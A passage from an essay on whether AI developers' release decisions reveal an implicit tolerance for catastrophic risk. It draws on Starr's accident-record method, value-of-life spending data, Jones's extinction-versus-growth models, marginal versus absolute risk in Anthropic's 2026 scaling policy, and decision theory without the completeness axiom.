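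The simplest solution is to ask people for their probabilities and their values separately. In medicine, a decision about surgery should arguably use the doctor's probabilities and the patient's values, which is impossible if the doctor gives only a decision. AI developers are in a similar position to the doctor. They may know more than anyone else about how their models behave, but they have no special authority on how bad it would be for everyone to die. A decision to release a model combines the two judgements, so outsiders can't keep the developer's probabilities and substitute their own values. Because outsiders can't infer the numbers from what developers do, they have good reason to ask for them.

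### Reading limits off accident records

People tried to infer risk limits from behaviour long before frontier models existed. In the best-known attempt, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr looked for the levels of accidental death that society accepts in return for the benefits of technology. He thought that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction, so he could infer them from national accident records. He also assumed that society's preferences would last long enough to guide later decisions, such as those about nuclear power.

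Starr estimated the risk of death and the monetary benefit of a range of activities, and plotted one against the other. He separated voluntary activities from involuntary ones. The involuntary ones in his data were motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He also compared miners' wages with their accident rates. He concluded that the public will accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that acceptable risk rises with about the third power of the benefit, so people accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He suggested that people judge other risks against the risk of death from disease, because more people had driven and flown as the dangers of each fell towards that level.

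Starr's results did not hold up when his data were reanalysed. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) used a computer to refit the curves and found that accepted risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones. The involuntary fit left out natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit and which he had placed arbitrarily on the chart. A tenfold increase in benefit would therefore justify about 63 times the risk on the voluntary curve and about a million times the risk on the involuntary one, compared with 1,000 times on Starr's curves. The two fitted curves also cross, so the thousandfold gap between voluntary and involuntary risks looks speculative. If that gap held for AI, the limit should be about a thousandth of the risk people accept when they choose a danger for themselves, because almost everyone who would die in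 an AI catastrophe is exposed involuntarily.

Only three points remained on the involuntary curve, and Otway and Cohen warned that moving one could change a fit drastically. A different estimate of the benefit could easily move a point. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year, based on the share of national income that might disappear without it. Otway and Cohen got about $100 by using the output of the utilities industry instead. They didn't claim that either figure was right, but under a cube law, a tenfold change in the benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000.

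The flaw in the mining data was that Starr had treated a miner's whole wage as payment for danger, when most of it pays for the work. Once Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for basic services, the relationship was roughly a straight line instead of a cube law. The break-even formula predicts a straight line for small risks when the loss, here a miner's life, stays the same. Even this is weak evidence of a limit, because larger mines generally paid more than smaller ones and had fewer accidents, so other things clearly affected wages too.

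This method makes it easy to mistake one cause for another. For example, while participation in driving grew about sevenfold, inflation-adjusted disposable income grew about fourfold. Perhaps Americans took up driving because they could now afford cars, and gave little thought to whether the death rate had become acceptable.

Accident records also give the actual risks, whereas a limit applies to perceived risks, which nobody recorded. Starr did attach caveats to his figures, and Otway and Cohen were mainly worried about readers who had begun to treat the figures as laws of behaviour.

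Psychologists and decision analysts then questioned whether such a number exists. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, classed methods like Starr's as "bootstrapping", which uses past decisions to guide new ones. They concluded that no single all-purpose number expresses the acceptable risk for a society, because each decision is a choice between particular alternatives and depends on people's values and beliefs. They also thought that the choice of method is political, since each method tends to favour particular interests. Bootstrapping, for example, favours existing industry practices.

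Fischhoff and colleagues also concluded that people may have no well-formed preferences about a hazard that raises new and subtle questions of value, and that their answers may depend on passing influences such as the wording of the question. This does more damage to the fourth premise. If the directors of an AI company would refuse a launch described as having a "1 in 100 chance of killing everyone" but approve it when told there is a "99% chance of a safe launch", they have no stable limit for better measurement to reveal. Fischhoff and colleagues still wanted decision-makers to acknowledge the value judgements in their decisions and to involve the public, so their scepticism about a hidden number doesn't justify keeping quiet about those judgements.

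### What society pays to save a year of life

Analysts can also estimate implicit values from spending, which avoids some of the problems with Starr's method because money is easier to measure than the benefit of electricity. An agency that knowingly pays $1 million to save one year of someone's life acts as if a year of life is worth at least $1 million. If it refuses to pay $2 million for another such year, it acts as if a year is worth less than $2 million. The payment gives a lower bound and the refusal gives an upper bound, as accepted and refused risks would.

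The largest collection of such figures is probably still *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), by Tengs and colleagues. They gathered published economic analyses of 587 ways of reducing premature death in the United States, from medical treatments to controls on toxic substances. Because the analyses used different methods, they revised the estimates where they could to fit common definitions, then compared the net cost of each measure per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention, and $2.8 million for toxin control, which is almost 150 times the medical figure.

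Some of the most expensive measures may never have been adopted, so a list of costs doesn't show what anyone chose to spend. A follow-up by Tengs and John Graham looked at actual spending on 185 measures. According to a summary from the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank, the US was spending $21.4 billion a year on them and saving about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures could have saved about 1,230,000 years of life. One measure controlled radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus. It cost $2.8 million a year and would save at most one life per decade, which comes to $5.4 million per year of life.

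Suppose a single agency paid for the phosphorus controls and turned down a medical treatment at $19,000 per year of life. The first decision would imply that a year of life is worth at least $5.4 million, and the second that it is worth less than $19,000, so no value is consistent with both. An observer can estimate quite precisely what each decision implies even when the agency holds no single value for a year of life.

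No single agency made all these decisions. *Risk within Reason*, by the economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi, says Americans rely on a mixture of individual, corporate and government choices, and calls the resulting system "deeply flawed". They think society worries too much about unlikely but vivid dangers and about new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, and does too little about voluntary risks such as driving and diet. Starr had treated much the same tolerance for voluntary risk as a preference to respect and as evidence of society's limit, but Zeckhauser and Viscusi consider it a mistake. The behaviour alone doesn't show who is right, so anyone who infers a limit from conduct has to decide first that the conduct was not an error.

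A company is more unified than a country, but its decisions also come from different people. Suppose a release committee refuses a 0.01% chance of helping terrorists kill thousands, while the head of security tolerates a 1% chance that thieves take the model and cause the same harm. If the benefits at stake are similar, the first decision implies a limit below 0.01% and the second a limit of at least 1%. The company then has two implicit limits and no overall limit to disclose. If someone asked for one, the committee and the head of security would have to agree on it, which might be the most useful result of asking. The fifth premise would still be wrong about this company, because it had no hidden overall limit before it was asked.

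### Working out a limit from stated values

Working out a risk limit from what someone says they value is much easier than inferring it from their behaviour, because it takes only simple arithmetic. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) does this for a society choosing between faster economic growth and a risk of extinction. He stresses that his models are meant to show which considerations matter, not to decide whether to shut AI down.

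In Jones's simpler model, AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up". Society chooses how long to run the AI, and survivors keep the higher standard of living for good. Running it for one more year is worthwhile if that year's risk, multiplied by the value of a year of life as a multiple of annual consumption, is less than the extra growth. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times an average person's annual consumption of $40,000. So society should start only if the yearly risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%, which allows a risk of 1% but rules out 2%.

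As people get richer, an extra dollar adds less to their wellbeing and a year of life becomes worth more dollars, so at some point they should stop running the AI. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, that point comes when the value of a year of life has risen from six times a year's consumption to ten times. How soon this happens depends on the risk-aversion coefficient, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a coefficient of 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accepts a total extinction risk of about 33%. At a coefficient of 2, it stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of about 4%. At 3, it stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of about 2%.

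These are the risks that society would end up taking at a yearly danger of 1%. Jones's second model produces limits in the strict sense. Here the risk of extinction comes all at once when society adopts the AI, and society should adopt it if the risk is below

1 − (value of the future without AI) / (value of the future with AI, if all goes well).

The model uses the same break-even formula. It values death at zero, so L is the whole value of the future without AI, and B is the value AI would add. In the model, consumption without AI grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting under three assumptions about what AI would bring.

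| Risk-aversion coefficient | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The limits for infinite consumption are low because, with a coefficient above 1, wellbeing can't rise past a ceiling, however much people consume. At a coefficient of 2, and with a year of life worth six years' consumption, today's average American is at 6 on a scale that stops at 7. Unlimited wealth would add only a sixth to the value of each year, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that anyway. With a coefficient of 1 or less there is no ceiling, and the model implies that infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

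The ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer lives. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and raises the limit from 1.9% to 26.5% at a coefficient of 3. With infinite consumption and the same coefficient, giving the future more weight lowers the limit from 2.6% to 0.9% if the death rate stays the same, because there is more to lose. If AI halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the limit from 26.9% to 91%, because the many people of the future would live longer too.

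Each of these limits depends on debatable assumptions. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones notes that many people would disagree and that their limits could be lower. He also leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a later model named after the slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, similarly depends on the curvature of utility. It cautions that economists estimate risk aversion from individuals, so using the same figure to decide how much existential risk humanity should accept requires a further assumption, which Jones also makes.

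Rich and poor people would also choose different limits. In the first model, with a coefficient of 2, someone with half the average American's consumption should be willing to start if the yearly risk is below 4%, because extra income would make a large difference to them. Someone with ten times the average should refuse if the risk is above about 0.14%. On these values, AI company executives should be among the most cautious people, at least if they are thinking of their own consumption.

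A developer that published its assumptions in this form would let outsiders check and dispute them. They would learn less from the limit alone. Aaronson's 2%, for instance, roughly fits both someone with a coefficient of 3 who expects AI to bring growth of 10% a year and someone with a coefficient of 2 who expects growth of about 3.4%. If outsiders knew only that a developer had gone ahead at an estimated 10% risk of extinction, they couldn't tell whether it cared about wealth almost without limit or was cautious about wealth and expected AI to double the human lifespan.

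## Accepting an option and accepting a risk

The third premise is that a developer that goes ahead accepts the probability of catastrophe that comes with its decision. Accepting a risk can mean taking an action that carries it, or judging that the risk itself is low enough to tolerate. The argument needs the second meaning because a risk limit is a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, but going ahead shows only that the developer accepted the risk in the first sense.

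Suppose a wildfire is closing in on a village and a driver can leave by two roads. The mountain road carries a 2% chance of a fatal crash, and the valley road 5%. If she stays, she will almost certainly die. She takes the mountain road, so she accepts a 2% risk of death in the first sense. She may still think a 2% risk is intolerable, and may have spent years asking the council for a safer road.

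If the mountain road's risk rose above 5%, she would take the valley road instead. But that threshold depends on the valley road's risk. If a rockfall raised the valley road's risk to 30%, she would take the mountain road even at a risk of almost 30%, though her attitude to dying would not have changed.

Going ahead is better evidence of tolerance when a safe alternative would have required little sacrifice. The taxi driver who jumps the opening bridge could have braked and lost five minutes. If he knew this and nobody was forcing him, it is hard to deny that he found a 1% chance of killing four people tolerable. A developer without competitors that releases a model a month early, before its safety tests are finished, is in a similar position. Most developers would say they are more like the driver in the fire. When Koessler and colleagues write that companies necessarily accept some level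 of risk, they are right that companies accept options that carry risk, but whether companies also find that risk tolerable depends on what else they could have done.

### Why no single number expresses acceptable risk

In 1980, Fischhoff and colleagues argued that no single number expresses acceptable risk because, strictly speaking, people accept options rather than risks. A risk is one of the things that come with an option, along with its costs and benefits.

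Suppose a household is choosing between two heaters. One costs £200 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a fatal fire. The other costs £2,000 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The household buys the cheaper one. A year later, a heater as safe as the expensive one goes on sale for £250, and the household switches. Its members care about money and safety exactly as much as before, but they now accept a tenth of the risk, so neither figure is "the" risk they find acceptable.

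In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) developed the point with examples from driving. Someone who accepts the ordinary dangers of a trip may accept a larger one to overtake a slow car, and on another evening may put off the drive home until well after the bars close. A level of risk that is fine in one setting can look horrendous in another. He thought people forget this so easily that they might do best to avoid the phrase "acceptable level of risk" and ask instead whether a technology, including its benefits, is acceptable.

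Fischhoff proposed that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. This is a much stricter test than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which can approve a technology that makes most people a little better off and a few people miserable. Defenders of such results say the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but Fischhoff points out that the winners don't actually have to compensate them.

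He proposes that a sample of citizens, rather like a jury, discuss the issues at length and decide which trade-offs a person with reasonable attitudes to risk would accept. Experts would then estimate how each technology affects different groups of people and apply the citizens' rules. He does not propose asking everyone about every case, because people could hold out for as much money as a company could afford, and some would refuse almost any risk at any price.

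AI would have trouble passing this test, because almost everyone would face the risk of a catastrophe, including people who gain little from the technology. In Jones's model, poorer people should accept more risk than richer ones, but only because AI raises everyone's consumption at the same rate. A farmer whose income stays the same gets none of that benefit. Under Fischhoff's rules, the developer would have to offer the farmer more benefit or less risk, or justify an exemption.

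Fischhoff also gives most weight to past decisions that people made with good information, after some thought and without coercion. He warns that analysts who drew standards from involuntary decisions would be "interpreting as acceptable whatever tradeoffs people have been forced to accept". A developer that says competition leaves it no choice is in effect asking outsiders to discount its decision as involuntary.

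### Limits for given alternatives

People can still state a limit for a particular set of alternatives. The driver in the fire could say in advance that she will take the mountain road if its risk is below 5%, and that she would take neither road if there were no fire. A developer could publish a low limit for a model with modest benefits, a higher one for a model that would speed up medical research, and another for when a careless rival is about to release something equally capable. Outsiders could then check each decision against the limit that applied. Fischhoff's own rules have this form, since they set in advance how much benefit each level of risk requires.

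They even include a level that does not depend on benefits. In a screening step, citizens would decide which risks are so small that the people exposed to them need nothing in return. Fischhoff didn't want analysts to set this level by watching which risks people ignore, because people may be unaware of a risk or unable to object to it. But anyone who sets such a level has stated a risk limit, though a very low one.

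Regulators have also set general ceilings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the objective that an average person near a nuclear plant should face a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents of no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. A second objective applies the same percentage to deaths from cancer. If someone's chance of dying in some other accident is 1 in 2,000 per year, the first objective allows a reactor risk of 1 in 2 million per year. This limit does not depend on the price of electricity or the dangers of coal. The NRC never made the objectives a regulation, but it used them in its guidelines for deciding when existing plants need improvements.

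Britain's scheme for nuclear power, which has a middle region between unacceptable and broadly acceptable risks, goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published a first version in 1988 because it believed the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks and how operators control them. HSE later extended the scheme beyond nuclear power and consulted on the result. According to its report *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE received over 150 responses, and nobody identified an area where the criteria would cause difficulties.

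After a court case about the pollutant vinyl chloride, the US Environmental Protection Agency surveyed the health risks that Americans face and the standards that various bodies apply, and found no fixed level that was acceptable in all cases. Fischhoff thought this was to the agencies' credit. He argued that a ceiling of one in a million on the lifetime risk at a factory's boundary treats a middle-aged worker who chose a cheap house near the gate the same as a child whose parents couldn't afford to move away when the factory opened.

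This objection largely does not apply to the British scheme, because a risk below its ceiling is not automatically acceptable. Fischhoff notes that HSE uses "tolerable" for risks that people put up with until a better trade-off can be found, and operators must still justify the risk that remains. Similarly, an AI developer could promise never to exceed a 1% risk without implying that it would be content with 0.9%. Fischhoff himself says that a fixed level gives operators a clear target, lets regulators settle the ethical questions once instead of case by case, and lets the public judge how well it is protected without mastering the technical details.

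These are good reasons to adopt a ceiling, but they do little to support the third premise. HSE arrived at its levels through an inquiry and years of consultation, not by inferring them from what nuclear operators were already doing.

### Total risk and added risk

A developer that accepts a risk in the fuller sense must have some probability in mind. The two main candidates are total risk, the whole probability of catastrophe if the developer proceeds, and added risk, the part of that probability due to the decision to proceed. Writers on AI usually call these absolute and marginal risk.

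*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines marginal risk more broadly, as a difference from some baseline. The baseline could be human performance, the models available in an earlier year, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. The choice of baseline can decide the outcome. Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty attack within a year of a new model's release is 0.55%.

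| Baseline | Risk at the baseline | Increase with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 0.10% | 0.45 percentage points |
| Only the models of 2023 | 0.12% | 0.43 percentage points |
| All models already available | 0.50% | 0.05 percentage points |

A developer that allowed a risk increase of up to 0.1 percentage points could release the model if it measured the increase against the last baseline, but not against either of the other two. Only the last row gives the risk that releasing the model would add, because the existing models will be there whatever the developer does.

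Williams and colleagues observe that added risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, since two models can be compared even when nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is overall. Added risk is also what matters to a developer that decides by expected value. In the break-even formula, a danger from holding back raised the limit on total risk about thirtyfold but did not change the limit on added risk.

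Withholding a model can also create risks. A less careful company may take the developer's customers, or the developer may lose the money and the access to advanced models that its safety research depends on. People also go without the model's benefits. Releasing the model could even reduce overall risk if it drew users away from a rival's more dangerous model.

However, a company needs to know a good deal about its rivals to rely on this. Williams and colleagues say it must establish that a rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Companies struggle to establish the first of these even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still working out whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

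The third step is no easier to defend, because lowering safeguards against terrorists leaves the risk unchanged only if the terrorists already know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues find the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The reasoning is even weaker for loss of control, because a second model with a 1% chance of escaping control could roughly double the risk.

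### Anthropic's change of policy in 2026

Anthropic used to commit publicly to not training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025).

Anthropic's restrictions always had an exception. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen them in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and then only in consultation with government authorities. It widened the exception in October 2024. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that its contribution to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and colleagues found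 that, by October 2025, at least six of thirteen published frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's clause is stricter than most because it requires the company to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to make competitors' behaviour central, where before it had mattered only in an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if others didn't match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead. It kept all its existing safeguards but turned some of its more demanding commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

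Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the risk to society depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

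The company must still publish a Risk Report every three to six months that analyses, for each kind of threat, the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify it. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution is small.

Anthropic has further duties if it concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its assessment, discuss the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects board members, must explicitly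 approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

An appendix adds promises about models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and these promises depend on the state of the race. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. Anthropic clarified in April that it may pause in other cases but has not promised to. These promises look a lot like the driver's conditional limit, because Anthropic demands more safety when it has time to wait than when it thinks waiting is dangerous. However, it attaches no probability to either case.

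Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the redesign, defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning. He also thinks a pause might not alarm governments, because a developer may be unable for a long time to show whether the risk is low or high. Anthropic had been unable to show this for biological weapons for more than nine months, despite a well-resourced randomised trial, and he fears that a company that paused in that position would seem to be raising a false alarm. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also argued that no company could meet some of the higher standards alone, and cited a RAND report's description of the strictest level of security as "currently not possible".

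Karnofsky's other main argument is that the old policy made it harder to assess models honestly. A finding that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a ruinous pause, so he felt enormous pressure to find that it had not. He doesn't believe the company made any unreasonable calls as a result. His argument is a serious objection to any strict limit, since a developer can always get below the limit by lowering its risk estimate. But judging models by marginal risk creates its own temptation, because a company can now justify more risk by overrating its competitors' models and underrating their safeguards.

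Williams and Freund think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They expect a weaker reaction if Anthropic reports that the risk is unacceptably high and then justifies deployment than if it had paused, which would have been a credible alarm. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more open, and note that Anthropic largely grades its own work. They still ended up moderately in favour of the change, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred candour to a promise it wouldn't keep.

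Some people felt misled. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

### Five developers with small shares

Suppose five developers each add two percentage points to a probability of catastrophe that would otherwise be zero, for a total of 10%. Each correctly calculates that if it stopped, the total would fall only to 8%, and considers its own share small. Each has a limit of three percentage points on the risk it adds, so all five go ahead. Everyone then faces a 10% risk that no board approved, even though each developer kept to its limit.

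The implicit risk tolerance argument is hard to apply to this case. Each developer can be said to have accepted two percentage points of risk, but nobody can be said to have accepted the full 10%, because the industry as a whole makes no decisions. At most, the argument supports the claim that each board knew about the other four developers and chose to join them.

A limit on total risk would have a different flaw. If every developer refused to proceed while the total was above 5%, each would have to stop even if the other four carried on. Once three had stopped, the total would be 4% and the other two could continue, but the limit does not determine which two. Someone would have to divide the 5% among the developers, perhaps at one percentage point each, and no single developer has the power to do that.

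In a footnote, Anthropic describes marginal risk analysis as taking account of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In the example, the five developers could avoid all ten percentage points of risk by stopping together. Each still counts eight as unavoidable, because it assumes the other four will continue. Karnofsky writes that he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible, but he doubts that it will. If he is right, the eight points are beyond any one company's control. So the dispute about marginal risk is largely about whether other companies would stop too.

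Added risks don't always sum to the total, either. Suppose that terrorists need only one unguarded model, that all five developers have left theirs unguarded, and that the chance of a successful attack is 10%. If one developer restored its safeguards, the chance would still be 10%, so each developer's added risk is zero, and all five would pass any limit on added risk, however strict. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a man who develops a fatal cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have fallen ill even if he had never worked there, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

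Comparison with others doesn't have to lower standards. European transport regulators use the principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is similar. Comparison becomes a problem when a company takes its most careless rival as the baseline. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has killed more people.

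### Accumulated risk and the unit of a limit

Small risks also add up over repeated releases, as Häggström warned. If each of n independent releases has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each release carries a 1% risk, the total risk over 20 releases is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To keep the total below 1%, the developer would have to limit the risk of each release to about 0.05%.

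A total risk of 18% over twenty releases is right for a developer that still puts the risk at 1% after every safe release, since it evidently thinks each release brings a new danger. A developer might object that its releases are not independent because the only danger is a 1% chance that its training method is unsafe, so the nineteen releases after the first add no risk. But a safe first release would then prove the method safe, and the developer's estimate for the second should drop to zero. The objection is stronger if the harm takes years to appear, since the developer can't yet tell whether its earlier releases were safe.

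Limits on added risk also let danger build up when the baseline moves. Suppose a company compares each model with the one before and allows the yearly risk to rise by 0.1 percentage points each time. After 20 releases, the yearly risk is two percentage points higher, though the company has never broken its rule. Risk can also build up across companies if each relaxes its safeguards slightly to match the last one that did. Williams and colleagues liken this to a frog in slowly heating water, and report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". Fixing the baseline at a particular year's models would at least make the increase visible.

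The unit of exposure matters as much for AI as it does for aircraft and reactors. Suppose five companies each release four models a year for five years, and always take all the risk a 1% limit allows. If the risks are independent, the total risk depends on the unit as follows.

| What the 1% limit applies to | Chance of catastrophe over five years |
|---|---|
| Each model | 63% |
| Each company in each year | 22% |
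| Each company over the five years | 4.9% |
| The whole industry in each year | 4.9% |
| The whole industry over the five years | 1% |

A limit per model lets a company take more risk by releasing more models, and a limit per company lets the public's risk rise with every new company that enters the market. Only an industry-wide limit caps the risk the public faces, but no single company can ensure that it is met.

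Yearly limits can also hide short periods of high danger. The American nuclear objectives are annual averages, and a paper from the NRC (1998) suggested that a separate goal might be appropriate for temporary conditions of substantially higher risk. If a reactor runs for one week at twenty times its normal risk, its average for the year rises by only about 37%.

An AI company could have a similar peak when its staff begin using a powerful new model before the safeguards are complete. Anthropic's Risk Reports assess its public models and its riskiest internal ones together, as of a given date, so they come closer to measuring risk per company than risk per model. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days, but the most dangerous weeks may be over by then.

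## Decisions that do not rest on a single probability

If every decision implies a single probability, a developer could be applying a precise limit that no one at the company can name. Theorems in decision theory seem to support that premise by showing that anyone whose preferences are orderly enough chooses as if they had assigned a probability to every event. A critic of the implicit risk tolerance argument can accept these theorems and still deny that developers' preferences are that orderly, or that they have to be.

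### The theorems of Ramsey and Savage

The philosopher Frank Ramsey outlined such a theorem in 1926 but did not fully prove it. The statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known version in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that Savage began with a person's preferences between acts, where an act determines the outcome in each possible state of the world. Walking without an umbrella, for example, is comfortable if it stays dry and miserable if it rains. From these preferences, Savage derived both the probabilities the person gives to the states and the values they put on the outcomes.

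Suppose a director of an AI company can have one of two free tickets. One pays £100 if criminals use the company's new model to shut down a hospital this year. The other pays £100 if she draws the only red ball from a bag of 1,000. If she prefers the hospital ticket, but switches to the ball ticket when the bag holds only 500 balls, she seems to think the probability of an attack is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500. Offering her the choice with other bag sizes would narrow that range towards a single number.

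Savage's axioms guarantee that this procedure works. Completeness means that the director can compare any two tickets, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. Under the "sure-thing principle", she ignores any state in which two tickets have the same outcome. If both pay £100 when it snows, the possibility of snow shouldn't affect her choice.

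The other axioms are more technical. Her ranking of the prizes must not depend on which event delivers them, which rules out state-dependent utility. The size of the prize must not change which event she would rather bet on. She must prefer at least one option to another, and she must be able to split events as finely as necessary, for example by adding coin tosses.

Someone who meets all these conditions chooses as if maximising expected value with exactly one probability function. Their values are also fixed, except for the zero and unit of the scale, which are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. The break-even probability depends only on the ratio between the gain from a successful release and the loss from a catastrophe, both measured from the value of not releasing, and changing the scale does not affect this ratio. A developer that satisfied Savage's axioms would therefore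 have a single risk estimate and, for given stakes, a single limit, as the fourth and fifth premises require.

However, the theorem derives probabilities from an orderly pattern of preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including some that nobody could choose, such as a miserable wet walk in dry weather. A developer makes a few release decisions a year, and any one of them fits countless pairs of estimates and limits, so the theorem does not show that each decision implies a probability.

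### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is hard to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether someone should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The directors of an AI company may have to compare curing a disease a year earlier with a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently losing control over AI, and they could still have no view after thinking about it for a month.

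Decision-makers might also lack a preference between releasing a model and holding it back because they can't compare the two, not because they are indifferent. If they were indifferent, any small extra benefit from release would decide the matter, but an extra £1,000 in profit won't settle it if they can't compare the options.

*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann 1962) showed that a theory of value much like the standard one could do without completeness, the assumption that a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. According to Hill (2018), economists have since dropped the assumption, some because they think real people's preferences have gaps and some because they think rationality doesn't require people to fill them. Later theorems show that, under the remaining axioms, a person's preferences fit a set of probability functions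 instead of a single one. The person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every function in the set.

This leaves open what to do when the functions disagree. The economist Truman Bewley proposed an answer in *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), named after Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainty without them. Bewley dropped completeness from Savage's theory and assumed inertia, meaning that people keep to the status quo unless they prefer an alternative.

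Suppose a release would bring a benefit of 1 and a catastrophe would bring a harm of 1,000, so the break-even probability is about 0.1%. The company's evidence fits any probability of catastrophe from 0.01% to 1%. The expected value of release is about +0.9 at the low end and about −9 at the high end. Neither releasing nor holding back is better across the whole range, so under Bewley's rule the company does not release the model. If it had already released an identical model, it would leave that model on the market under the same rule. An observer who assumed a single probability would conclude that the company put the risk above 0.1% in the first case and below 0.1% in the second.

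What a release shows about a company's break-even point depends on what counts as the status quo. If the status quo is holding back, a release shows that even the highest probability in the company's range was below that point. But a company that releases a new model every few months may regard its release schedule as the status quo. It would then go ahead unless stopping looked better across the whole range, so a release would show only that the lowest probability was not above the break-even point. A company that can choose its own status quo can therefore use Bewley's defense of inertia as rational to justify almost any decision.

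In this example only the risk estimate is a range, so the company still has a single limit. The break-even probability comes from the company's values, and it stays at 0.1% however unsure the company is about the danger. The limit becomes a range only if the values have gaps too, for example because the directors can't say how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit. Some of the later theorems allow for this by using a set of values as well as a set of probabilities. Many developers probably have gaps of both kinds, since questions such as how much future generations count are at least as hard as questions about how AI models behave.

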